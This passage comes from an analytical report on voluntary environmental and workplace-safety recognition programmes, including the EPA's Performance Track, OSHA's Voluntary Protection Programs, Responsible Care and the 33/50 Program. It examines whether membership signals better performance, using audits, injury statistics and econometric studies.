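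A third comparison looks worse for the programme. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, working for Coglianese and Nash, examined the 129 members that appeared in an EPA model of health risks from toxic releases. The model ranks facilities first by the pounds they release and then by a score that also reflects the chemicals' toxicity and how many people they might reach. If members had been typical of the facilities in the model, 25% would have fallen into each quarter.

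| Quarter of all ranked facilities | Members, by pounds released | Members, by risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 21% | 20% |
| Second | 15% | 16% |
| Third | 22% | 36% |
| Highest | 43% | 29% |

On both measures, 64% of these members were in the worse half. Accounting for toxicity and exposure moved some of them out of the highest quarter, but only into the second highest.

These rankings do not adjust for a facility's size, output or industry. This is probably why members looked worse than most facilities here but better than average in the auditors' sample, which compared them with their own sectors. The rankings also leave out the two-thirds of members with no risk data. The rankings cannot show that members were badly run, but total risk matters more to people living nearby than risk per unit of output, and membership did not indicate that total risk was low.

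### Extroverts, not necessarily leaders

To find out what distinguished members, Coglianese and Nash compared five of them with five facilities that had never applied. They chose the members at random from one region, after excluding Johnson & Johnson sites and facilities not in the Toxics Release Inventory. They matched each member with a plant in the same industry that had a similar workforce, compliance record and surrounding community.

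The facilities in each pair were much alike. All ten had some kind of environmental management system, and nine had reduced their toxic releases. The differences emerged in interviews with the environmental managers. Managers at member facilities said that their bosses supported joining, and some called it an easy decision because they were already doing most of what the programme required. They described membership as a form of advertising and valued their relationships with regulators and community groups. One manager at a non-member plant said of joining, "You just can't do everything." Managers at these plants were more interested in complying with the law, avoiding accidents and running an efficient business.

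Ten plants are too few to settle the matter. The researchers also paired plants with similar compliance records, so they could not have found that members complied better. The interviews are more useful for explaining why two plants with similar records made different choices.

A larger survey found a similar pattern. The researchers surveyed every past applicant and a random selection of facilities in four industries with many members. The article gives the number of facilities surveyed as 3,947 in one place and 3,346 in another, and 678 replied. Applicants rated government recognition as more important than non-applicants did, with an average of 3.8 against 3.0. They also sought the opinions of community and environmental groups more often (3.1 against 2.3) and were more than twice as likely to sell only directly to consumers. The two groups rated exemption from inspections almost identically,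 which suggests that a wish to avoid inspectors did not distinguish applicants from other facilities.

The survey contains some evidence that applicants performed better. On average, they said they went beyond legal requirements in 4.7 of nine areas, compared with 3.4 for facilities that had not applied, and they rated their own environmental performance at 4.6 out of 5. But people who care about recognition may also describe themselves more generously, and even the facilities that had not applied rated themselves at 4.2.

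Coglianese and Nash call Performance Track members organisational "extroverts" because they stood out for wanting to engage with outsiders. The researchers found no comparable difference in environmental performance. In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, they report no evidence that members were generally less than decent environmental actors, and none that they systematically outperformed similar facilities. The data were weak, so members may have been somewhat better, but the EPA had no good basis for telling the public that they were.

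The survey also shows why outsiders should not infer much from a facility's absence from Performance Track. Of the respondents outside the programme, 52% had never heard of it and another 26% knew only a little about it. Under the unravelling argument, a firm's silence reveals that it has something to hide, but this cannot apply to a facility that doesn't know the programme exists. Applicants did worry less than others that membership would bring closer government scrutiny (2.55 against 3.24), which fits the idea that scrutiny deters firms with poor records, but fits equally well with the idea that extroverts don't mind scrutiny.

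### The participation paradox

EPA officials tried throughout the programme's life to recruit more members, partly by offering better rewards. Coglianese and Nash argue that better rewards were unlikely to attract more members, because the EPA's voluntary programmes with larger rewards had fewer members. They call this pattern the participation paradox.

In late 2005 they examined 29 partnership programmes, in which a firm makes a commitment and the agency rewards it. They scored each from 1 to 3 for how strict its entry requirements were. A programme that required a short form and a general promise scored 1, and Performance Track scored 3. They also scored the rewards from 1 to 3, giving 2 for public recognition and 3 for anything more, such as relief from regulations.

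Stricter programmes offered larger rewards and tended to have fewer members. SunWise, at one extreme, required a form, sent back information about sun protection, and had about 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures, at the other, required days of training, offered chemical companies faster regulatory review, and had eight member firms. The median programme gained about 34 members a year.

Larger rewards can discourage firms from joining because of the entry requirements that come with them. Rewarding regulated companies is politically risky, so officials raise the requirements along with the rewards. If an agency adds a benefit to a badge, but the new paperwork and checks cost each applicant twice what the benefit is worth, fewer firms will gain by joining. Something similar happened with Performance Track in 2005, when the EPA proposed to expand the program's benefits. Environmental groups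 objected that the entry criteria were too weak to justify the new benefits, and the EPA eventually adopted only modest changes.

The evidence from the 29 programmes is rough because far more organisations could join SunWise than could design a new chemical, and the researchers had too few programmes to adjust for such differences. Several states offer a better comparison because they run programmes with more than one tier. In 2011 North Carolina had 97 facilities in its easiest tier and little more than a dozen in each of the two harder ones. Wisconsin had 82 in its easiest tier and 6 in its hardest. Even in these states, some of the drop may reflect how few facilities could meet the higher standard.

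In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash had predicted that demanding programmes would stay small. Performance Track's record shows that a small membership does not guarantee quality. Its members were less than 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 American facilities with environmental permits. Its entry requirements were among the strictest of any EPA programme, but they were strict about forms, procedures and reports. In the survey, facilities that had not applied were more concerned about the time the paperwork would take than applicants were (3.44 against 3.02). The burden of joining seems to have depended on whether a facility had spare staff and enjoyed dealing with government, not on how much it polluted, so the requirements did little to separate clean facilities from dirty ones.

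### The case for the programme

EPA officials disputed much of this criticism, and some of their replies are persuasive. They pointed out that members were making progress on matters the law did not cover, such as energy use and wildlife habitat. Toxic releases are only one part of a facility's environmental record, so a member could have done excellent work that none of the comparisons measured. But the EPA had no figures on these matters for non-members either.

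The officials also had a fair answer to the auditors' most damaging statistic, that only 2 of 30 members had met all their commitments. They said that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that members in the sample had met more than half of their commitments. The two figures are compatible, because a facility with an even chance of meeting each of four commitments will meet all four only about 6% of the time, which is close to 2 in 30. A programme that punished every missed target would encourage members to set easy ones. Although the EPA disagreed with its Office of Inspector General about how to judge the programme, it accepted all of the auditors' recommendations, including one to add members' toxic releases and compliance to the programme's criteria.

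The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, said in 2006 that some members were releasing more toxic chemicals than before they joined, and that 14 members appeared to have broken federal environmental law at least six times in three years. The EPA replied that some of the increases came from higher production or from new ways of estimating releases. Higher production is a reasonable defence for a growing plant's increased releases, but it does not explain the alleged violations.

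Performance Track's reputation is not evidence about its members' pollution. Supporters could also cite a 2006 award from Harvard's Kennedy School, listed in the EPA's *Performance Track Origins and Endorsements*, which placed the programme among the top 50 innovations in American government, and the similar programmes run by more than 20 states. Lisa Jackson called Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value" in December 2008, a month before she took over the EPA, and announced its closure in March 2009.

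Hassell, Clancy and colleagues (2010) reached a milder verdict in *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, a RAND study that the EPA had commissioned before the closure. They judged that the programme's concepts, design and implementation had "mixed success". They thought the EPA should keep experimenting with voluntary programmes, but focus them more tightly and look for new ways to validate environmental performance independently. They also regretted the loss of the second tier. With only one level of membership, facilities earned recognition by being admitted, and the EPA could not give more credit to those that later performed better.

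## Accident records at officially recognised workplaces

The EPA modelled Performance Track on an older workplace safety scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, has run VPP since 1982. Coglianese and Nash count about 2,200 member sites in December 2015, out of some 8 million American workplaces. OSHA exempts members from routine inspections and lets them fly a VPP flag. A senior OSHA official described them to Congress as "the best of the best".

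Unlike the EPA, OSHA compares each applicant's record with the rest of its industry before granting the badge. VPP's history therefore gives some idea of how much outsiders can learn from a badge when the organiser checks safety performance.

### How a site reaches the Star level

Almost every member holds VPP's top level, Star. Under OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), an applicant for Star calculates two rates over the last three full calendar years. The total rate covers every recordable injury or illness, which generally means one that needed more than first aid. The serious-case rate covers only cases that kept someone off work, restricted their duties or moved them to another job. Each rate is the number of cases divided by the total hours worked, multiplied by 200,000, the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Both rates leave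 out deaths, which OSHA handles separately.

Both rates must be below the national average for the industry in at least one of the three most recent years, and the applicant may choose the year. OSHA adopted this rule in 2003 because the averages can vary sharply from year to year. Coglianese and Nash cite the petroleum industry, where the average total rate went from 2.5 in 1999 to 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. A site with a rate of 3.6 could meet today's test by choosing 2000, although its rate was over 40% higher than the mean of the three averages.

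Under an easier rule for small sites, a site may use the best three of its last four years if two cases in a year would be enough to put it at or above its industry's average. Where the average is 2.5, this covers sites with up to 80 workers.

The applicant also needs a safety management system that has worked for at least a year, no open OSHA investigation, and no willful violation of the law in the past five years. If the workers have a union, it must support the application or state that it has no objection. Filling in the application takes about 200 hours.

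An evaluation team then visits, usually for four days, to read the injury logs, walk through the site and interview workers. The site has up to 90 days to correct any breach of OSHA's rules that the team finds. If the site handles highly hazardous chemicals, a specially trained auditor also reviews how it prevents fires, explosions and leaks. This review matters because a refinery can have very few cuts and sprains and still be at risk of an explosion.

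VPP therefore goes well beyond self-certification. It checks applicants more thoroughly than Performance Track did, because the EPA admitted applicants to that programme without visiting them first. But the VPP visit has two weaknesses as a test.

Employees of companies already in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs often help to evaluate sites. OSHA trains them as "special government employees", and their own companies keep paying them. According to Laihow (2025), in *Remarks for Voluntary Protection Programs Participants' Association 2025 Safety+ Symposium*, there were 1,161 of them, and more than 70% of site evaluations included at least one. These evaluators know what a well-run plant looks like, and they have a reason to protect the programs' reputation. But their companies will need the same kind of review in a few years, which may make them reluctant to fail anyone.

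The other weakness is that an unsafe applicant risks little by letting the team in. OSHA can use the team's findings for enforcement only if the site refuses to correct a hazard, the team recommends action and the head of the agency agrees. This encourages sites to be open about their problems, but it also removes most of the penalty that would deter unsafe sites from applying.

### How far luck can carry a small site

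Serious hazards do not produce injuries on a regular schedule. A careless workplace can go three years with few accidents, and a careful one can have a bad run. The Poisson formula, which statisticians use for counts of rare and independent events, shows how much this matters. If a site expects m cases over a period, its chance of having exactly k is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

In an industry with a national average of 2.5 cases a year per 100 workers, a 50-worker site with average risk would have 3.75 cases over three years on average. Three cases would give it a rate of 2.0, and four would give it 2.7, so its rate would be below the national average if it had three or fewer. The chance of that is 48%. For a site with twice the risk, which would average 7.5 cases, the chance is about 6%.

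At a site with 20 workers, the limit is one case in three years. The average site passes 56% of the time, and a site twice as dangerous passes 20% of the time. The small-site rule raises all these chances, as the table shows.

| Site's true injury rate | 50 workers, ordinary rule | 50 workers, best three of four years | 20 workers, ordinary rule | 20 workers, best three of four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
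| Half the national average | 88% | 98% | 83% | 96% |
| Equal to the national average | 48% | 75% | 56% | 81% |
| Twice the national average | 6% | 15% | 20% | 41% |

OSHA has a fair reason for the small-site rule, since without it one bad year could shut out a site that really is twice as safe as its industry. But if 100 average sites and 100 sites twice as dangerous applied, all with 20 workers, about 81 of the average sites and 41 of the dangerous ones would meet the injury test. About a third of the sites that passed would therefore be the more dangerous ones.

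These figures cover only the total rate. Sites must also meet the requirement for the serious-case rate, which lowers their chances of passing somewhat. However, the choice of year for the national average improves their chances. If that average had been 2.8 in just one of the three years, the average site with 50 workers could have four cases and still pass under the ordinary rule, raising its chance from 48% to 68%.

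Luck matters much less at large sites. A 500-worker plant with twice the average injury rate would have, on average, 75 cases in three years, and would almost never have the 36 or fewer needed to qualify. A VPP flag is much better evidence of a low injury rate at a big factory than at a small depot, but the flag does not show how many people work at the site.

Even at a large site, passing the injury test shows only that the site's injury record is better than average. Coglianese and Nash point out that close to half the sites in an industry could meet this standard if safety followed a normal distribution. They also doubt that the management system distinguishes members from other sites, since such systems are common and OSHA tells applicants that there is no single correct way to design one.

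### Few rejections and fewer expulsions

At least four of OSHA's ten regions have tracked applications to its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982, and by early 2013 they had approved between 83% and 99% of them. Where 99% of applicants are approved, members can be safer than other workplaces only if the applicants were already safer.

Sites with bad records probably rule themselves out, because the injury threshold is public and a site can work out its own rates before it spends 200 hours on an application. A plant manager who knows of serious hazards may also not want a team of experts walking around the site for four days, even with little risk of a fine. In 1983, employers told researchers working for OSHA that they feared joining might lead to interference or enforcement.

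But OSHA also had reasons to approve applications. It first expected few sites to qualify for Star. In 2002, its head, John Henshaw, announced that he wanted membership to grow tenfold to 8,000 sites, and the national office began setting each region a target for new approvals. By the end of 2008, almost 200 members were federal workplaces, including 157 postal facilities and seven of OSHA's own area offices.

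OSHA rarely removes sites from VPP. Coglianese and Nash obtained records of 1,421 sites that had left the program by the summer of 2015. OSHA had terminated 31 of them and asked another 13 to leave because their injury rates were too high. These 44 sites were 3% of departures and a little over 1% of the roughly 3,600 sites that had ever belonged. By comparison, the EPA removed or refused to renew about one in ten members of its Performance Track program in under a decade.

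As at Performance Track, some of the other sites may have left to avoid being expelled. Under OSHA's current rules, a site that withdraws to avoid termination can apply again one year after the enforcement case closes, while a terminated site must wait three years. A site that withdraws must take down its flag but may keep its plaque on display, so visitors could easily mistake it for a current member. OSHA also removes the site's application and evaluation reports from the public file.

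Coglianese and Nash nevertheless think OSHA did not force out most of the sites that left the programme. They cite the agency's wish to expand the programme and the number of sites that stayed in it despite deaths or poor injury rates.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that 12% of the scheme's sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that one site had a rate four times the average.

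Some of these sites may simply have been unlucky. The share of members with fewer than 100 workers grew from 28% in 2003 to 39% in 2008, according to Insurance Journal. If all of these had 50 workers and were truly twice as safe as their industry, each would still have a 12% chance of exceeding an industry average of 2.5 over three years, so about 5% of all members would exceed the average by chance. On these rough assumptions, bad luck could explain somewhat less than half of GAO's figure. It is a poor explanation for the rest, because a large site that is twice as safe as its industry will almost never exceed the average by chance.

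GAO reviewed the 30 sites in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) where someone had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's policy was to review a site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay, but the VPP files did not show what regional staff had done. GAO learned from interviews with officials that 17 of the sites had kept their membership. One of them had had three separate fatal accidents. Another had received ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious and one for discrepancies in its injury log.

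A death does not prove that a site is badly run, and GAO's count does not show whether members had more or fewer deaths per worker than other employers. In 2011 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported 80 deaths at VPP sites since 2000, and that count has the same limits. But OSHA was calling these sites exemplary when it had no record of checking whether they still were.

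GAO also found that nobody knew whether VPP reduced injuries. After GAO recommended an evaluation in 2004, OSHA hired the polling company Gallup to do one. Gallup used data from a limited number of members and did not compare them with non-members, so it could not separate the programme's effect from differences that existed before members joined. GAO rejected the study as a measure of effectiveness because of its design and low response rates. OSHA officials acknowledged the study's limitations but had no plans for another.

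The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) concluded that OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only exemplary sites stayed in the program. It found that 157 members, or 9%, had injury rates above their industry's average. Adding sites that OSHA had cited for breaking safety rules raised the share to 13%, as described in Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*.

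Such sites could stay in the programme for up to six years. Three or four years might pass before OSHA re-evaluated a site, which then had two more years to bring its rate down. During that time, a job-seeker would see the same flag there as at any other member site.

OSHA also could not give the auditors a definite list of members, and its records gave totals ranging from 1,743 to 1,859. According to ISHN, a safety trade magazine, the auditors chose a sample by judgement and found that 60% of the injury rates OSHA used differed by more than half from the source documents. The sample was not random, so the error rate for VPP as a whole could have been lower. OSHA's head at the time, David Michaels, accepted the recommendations but said that the "vast majority" of members had exemplary safety systems.

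OSHA tightened its procedures after GAO's audit. It began checking regional files every year and created an "inactive" status for sites where someone had died. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2017) found that OSHA staff had followed up appropriately on all 23 members that reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016. However, staff could not be sure of hearing about every death among contract workers, because they relied on the sites and workers to report them.

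Under the 2026 manual, a member that reports a death becomes inactive within 30 days, and OSHA asks it to take down its flag and plaque. If the death was work-related and OSHA issues citations, the regional office starts to terminate the site's membership unless it decides not to after a review. These rules are much stricter than the practice GAO found in 2009.

### OSHA's own figures

The most favourable evidence for VPP comes from OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates*. It covers 1,006 non-construction members with more than 308,000 employees. On average, their total injury rate was 53% below their industry's average, and their serious-case rate was 59% below. For the 277 members that handle highly hazardous chemicals, the rates were 64% and 67% below. OSHA estimates that members avoided 3,605 injuries and illnesses that year.

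Members enter these data themselves in an online portal, and OSHA states that it reviews and confirms them. In response to GAO's 2009 audit, OSHA began requiring evaluation teams to compare a site's logs with the rates it reported, but a team visits a Star site only once every three to five years. The logs can also be wrong, because managers who want to keep their site's recognition have a reason to classify a borderline injury as first aid, which excludes it from the rate.

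OSHA also reports that 479 of the members had no recordable injuries in 2024. A small site can often achieve this without being safer than average. At an average rate of 2.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, a 20-worker site would have none in 61% of years.

The average gap of more than half is harder to dismiss. An average site could join after three lucky years, but its injury rate would then tend to return to the industry average. If most members were like that, their combined rate in 2024 would have been close to average. Unless under-recording is very widespread, members probably have fewer injuries than their industries as a whole. The EPA could not show a comparable advantage for Performance Track members.

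OSHA's estimate that VPP prevented 3,605 injuries assumes that members would otherwise have had the average injury rate for their industry, but OSHA accepts only sites whose rates are already below an industry average. Its annual evaluation has no figures for similar sites outside VPP or for members before they joined, so it cannot show whether the programme prevented injuries. An industry average also combines sites of different sizes that may do quite different work.

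### The case for VPP and its expansion

Supporters argue that VPP makes good use of scarce inspectors. In 2015, OSHA had about 2,200 inspectors for 8 million workplaces. If members are safer than average as a group, it makes sense to send inspectors elsewhere, even if some members do not deserve their status. OSHA can still inspect a member after a complaint, a serious injury or a death. The argument is sound, but leaving members off the routine inspection list frees few inspectors, because members made up only about 0.03% of workplaces in 2015.

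OSHA originally argued that employers and workers understand their own site's hazards better than a visiting inspector does. VPP gives them a reason to use that knowledge, and members' employees who evaluate other sites can spread it. Workers at member sites have described OSHA's inspectors as "partners, not adversaries". The members' association, which offers mentoring to other workplaces, welcomed the latest changes to VPP. Its chairperson, Terry Schulte, said in ISHN's *VPPPA Comments on OSHA's Realignment of VPP Core Elements* (2026) that they would help every workplace reach the level that VPP sites represent. These benefits are plausible, and a scheme could deliver them even if membership were a poor guide to safety for outsiders, but nobody has measured them well.

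The Labor Department has recently moved further towards voluntary methods. In August 2025 OSHA's acting head, Amanda Wood Laihow, told the members' association that the department was extending its self-audit tools, which employers use to check their own compliance with labour law. She said such tools could make a formal investigation less likely. She also announced six steps to expand OSHA's recognition schemes, including more outreach to small businesses, wider use of members' employees as evaluators, and a new Safety Champions Program that pairs beginners with volunteer advisers. Adding more small members would make recognition a less reliable sign of safety, because the injury test works worst at small sites.

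The manual that took effect on 16 June 2026 put much of this into practice. It also created VPP Elite, a level for sites that have been in VPP for at least 15 years. Over the past five years, an Elite site must have had injury rates below its industry's average, no work-related deaths and no serious citations. It must also supply at least one employee to evaluate other sites. In return, OSHA visits it only every seven to eight years.

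Elite's injury test is much more demanding than Star's, at least if a site has to beat the average in each of the five years separately. With an average of 2.5 cases per 100 workers a year, a site with 50 workers could have no more than one case in any year. An average site of that size would have about an 11% chance of passing, and one twice as dangerous about 0.2%. Half of the 50-worker sites that were truly twice as safe as average would also fail, so the test favours large sites, whose rates vary less from year to year.

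The longer gap between visits is more worrying. A site that breaks one of the Elite conditions is supposed to return to the ordinary schedule within 30 days, but OSHA will learn of a rising injury rate mainly from the site's own annual report. A plant with an excellent record could change its managers, lose its best safety staff and start recording fewer of its injuries, and no evaluation team would have to visit for years.

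OSHA also introduced VPP Emeritus for sites with at least 25 years at the Star level. These sites leave VPP, go back on the inspection lists and may no longer present themselves as members, but they can buy a brass plate that records their history. OSHA does not plan to monitor them.

VPP still has no statute of its own, and OSHA bases it on a general passage in the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act about encouraging employers to reduce hazards. Members of Congress have introduced bills in several sessions to write the programme into law, which would make it harder for a future administration to close it the way the EPA closed Performance Track.

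## Comparing members with non-members across programmes

OSHA's figures could not show how much of VPP members' advantage came from joining. Economists have tried to measure this for several other programmes by comparing members with carefully chosen non-members. Most of this research concerns pollution. It focuses mainly on the American chemical industry's Responsible Care code of conduct and the EPA's 33/50 Program, which companies joined by letter.

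### How researchers separate selection from effect

Members tend to be larger than other firms, so a simple comparison of averages makes them look bad. Researchers can correct for this with a regression, which estimates how releases usually vary with size, industry and other recorded characteristics, and whether members differ from non-members after allowing for these.

Some of the remaining gap may have existed before anyone joined. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, deal with this by a standard method called difference-in-differences:

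estimated effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before).

The change among non-members is used to estimate how members would have changed without the programme. When the two groups start far apart, the result can depend on whether the change is measured in tons or percentages. Suppose members' releases fall from 100 tons to 80 while non-members' fall from 50 to 40. Members cut 10 tons more than non-members, which suggests the programme worked, but both groups cut their releases by 20%, which suggests it had no effect.

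Matching makes members and non-members more comparable. The researcher uses each plant's characteristics before the programme to predict how likely it was to join, then pairs each member with a non-member that was about as likely to join. This accounts only for recorded characteristics. If a plant gets a new manager who likes both joining programmes and cutting waste, and the data don't capture this, the researcher will attribute the manager's work to the programme.

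To deal with hidden differences of this kind, economists look for an "instrument", something that affects whether a firm joins but does not otherwise affect the plant's performance. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less, because it already has to make some of the improvements the programme requires. Membership then also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where it faces no such pressure. If pollution in Louisiana changes, membership is a likely cause. The reasoning fails if Dow simply copies its new equipment from one plant to the other, and no statistical test can rule this out.

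### What the release figures can hide

Nearly all the pollution studies rely on the TRI. Plants report a chemical to it only if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of that chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. A plant that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 can stop reporting it, and its recorded releases then drop to zero although its actual releases have barely changed.

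The TRI also measures releases in pounds, though some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of Responsible Care, weighted each chemical by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Other toxicity scales can rank plants quite differently. King and Lenox's scale had a correlation of only 0.43 with one that the EPA was developing.

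The TRI also does not record how much a plant produces, so researchers usually divide releases by the number of employees, which makes a plant look dirtier if it automates. Plants do report the ratio of this year's production to last year's, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider these ratios close to useless because a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

King and Lenox raise the possibility that members report more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they are. If the bias stays constant, comparing each plant with its own past removes it. But if joining makes a plant report more carefully, the programme will seem to have increased the plant's pollution.

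Figures that firms must report are still better than those they volunteer. Griffiths and colleagues cite work by Kim and Lyon on the US Department of Energy's voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions. Firms that took part increased their emissions, while firms that stayed out reduced theirs.

### Responsible Care before outside audits

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing their waste and releases, but each firm decided by how much and assessed its own progress in an annual report that its chief executive signed.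 One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. Firms were more likely to be members if they were dirtier than expected, operated in dirtier branches, were large or had well-known names.

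Theory predicts this adverse selection when a badge is awarded without checks, but the effect was weak. The correlation between membership and a firm's emissions relative to its peers was 0.08, so membership accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Membership correlated more strongly with the firm's size (0.30) and with how dirty its branch of the industry was (0.27). Someone who saw the Responsible Care logo could infer that the firm was probably large and in a dirty branch, but could infer almost nothing about how well it ran its plants.

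Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers, by about 0.05 of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past, this difference was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power because it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

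Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to correct for selection into membership. In a draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, a plain regression put members' pollution per employee roughly a quarter higher than that of comparable non-members. The correction shrank the gap to about 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that most of it came from the kind of firm that joined. Their published 2013 version used a larger sample of 3,278 plants but found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Average pollution in the industry was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset about four years of the decline.

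The estimate changes from 5% to 16% between versions, so its exact size is unreliable. But neither version, nor any of King and Lenox's models, shows any sign that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. They combined OSHA's accident records with data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

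In a given year, 1.59% of member plants had such an accident, compared with 1.12% of other plants. However, member plants were also much larger. In the authors' draft on pollution, which used a similar sample, member plants averaged 264 employees and other plants 102. Dividing the accident rates by these averages gives roughly 0.6 accidents a year per 10,000 workers at member plants and 1.1 at other plants. A family living next to a plant might therefore see membership as a warning, while a worker choosing between two jobs might find it mildly reassuring.

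To estimate the effect of joining, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic releases. The law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so firms with a high share had to change less if they signed a code that also asked for cuts. The equipment that removes these pollutants, such as incinerators for waste gas, has little to do with preventing falls or explosions. The table gives the resulting estimates for member plants as the chance of an accident in a year.

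| Type of accident | If the plants had not joined | As members | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31% | 1.32% | 2.99 points (69%) |
| Accidents involving process safety or a breach of rules related to the codes | 6.70% | 0.95% | 5.75 points (86%) |

These numbers cannot all be right, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first and so cannot be more common. The first row also implies that without Responsible Care, its members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members did. Both estimates were statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Matching similar plants instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 29%. This is more plausible, although matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between plants.

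A code without penalties could plausibly prevent accidents but not pollution. An explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, and managers can make one less likely at little cost by paying closer attention. Cutting toxic releases often requires new equipment, and the company may get nothing back if the law doesn't restrict those releases. If this explanation is right, Responsible Care helped firms do what was already in their interest.

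### What changed when audits became compulsory

In response to King and Lenox's criticism, the industry said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later made independent certification of management systems compulsory. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

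The new rule gave researchers something close to an experiment, because the same programme ran first without outside audits and then with them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and instrumental variables to correct for selection. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

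*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. However, the study may have missed a moderate improvement, because serious accidents are rare. If accidents were as uncommon as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, the study's 10,315 yearly observations would include only about 130 of them, too few to rule out such an improvement.

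What the auditors check may explain why the audits did not reduce pollution. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, reports that a company has to show that it has a management system and is making progress, but the standard sets no required level of emissions. The draft also reports that laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original codes by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members had to do most of the same things by then, so the audits had less to add.

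The American Chemistry Council still presents its results without a comparison group, so they don't show whether members did better than other chemical companies. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. The previous year's edition reported a 2% increase since 2017, alongside a 14% rise in the number of facilities reporting these pollutants.

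### A programme that firms joined by letter

The EPA launched the 33/50 Program in 1991 to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies, and about 1,300 agreed to take part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, explain that a company did not have to set a numerical target and faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out. Many companies still sent the EPA detailed timetables and targets, according to Resources' *A voluntary approach to environmental regulation*.

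According to the EPA, the programme reached its 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began. A company that had cut its releases from 100 tons to 60 by 1991 could join, make no further cuts, and still count as having beaten the first target.

Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants cut their releases by more than non-participants. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) disputed this, arguing, according to Innes and Sam (2008), that the effect vanishes once the analysis accounts for time. Releases of these chemicals were falling across American industry in the early 1990s, and ignoring that trend can make it look like an effect of the programme. Griffiths and colleagues add that Vidovic and Khanna attributed the earlier result mostly to the early baseline.

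Vidovic and Khanna used a narrower test in their 2011 study. Among 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, they compared those that had made their own commitment to the EPA with those that had not. The plants with a commitment reduced their releases of the 17 chemicals no more than the others did. This design removes differences between companies that joined and companies that didn't, but it would miss any reduction that a company spread across all its plants. It therefore cannot show that joining had no effect on the company as a whole.

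Other researchers still find benefits. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution-prevention practices, after correcting for selection. Griffiths and colleagues report that Innes and Sam, and later Bi and Khanna, found that firms which regulators had inspected before the programme were more likely to join and to cut their releases as participants.

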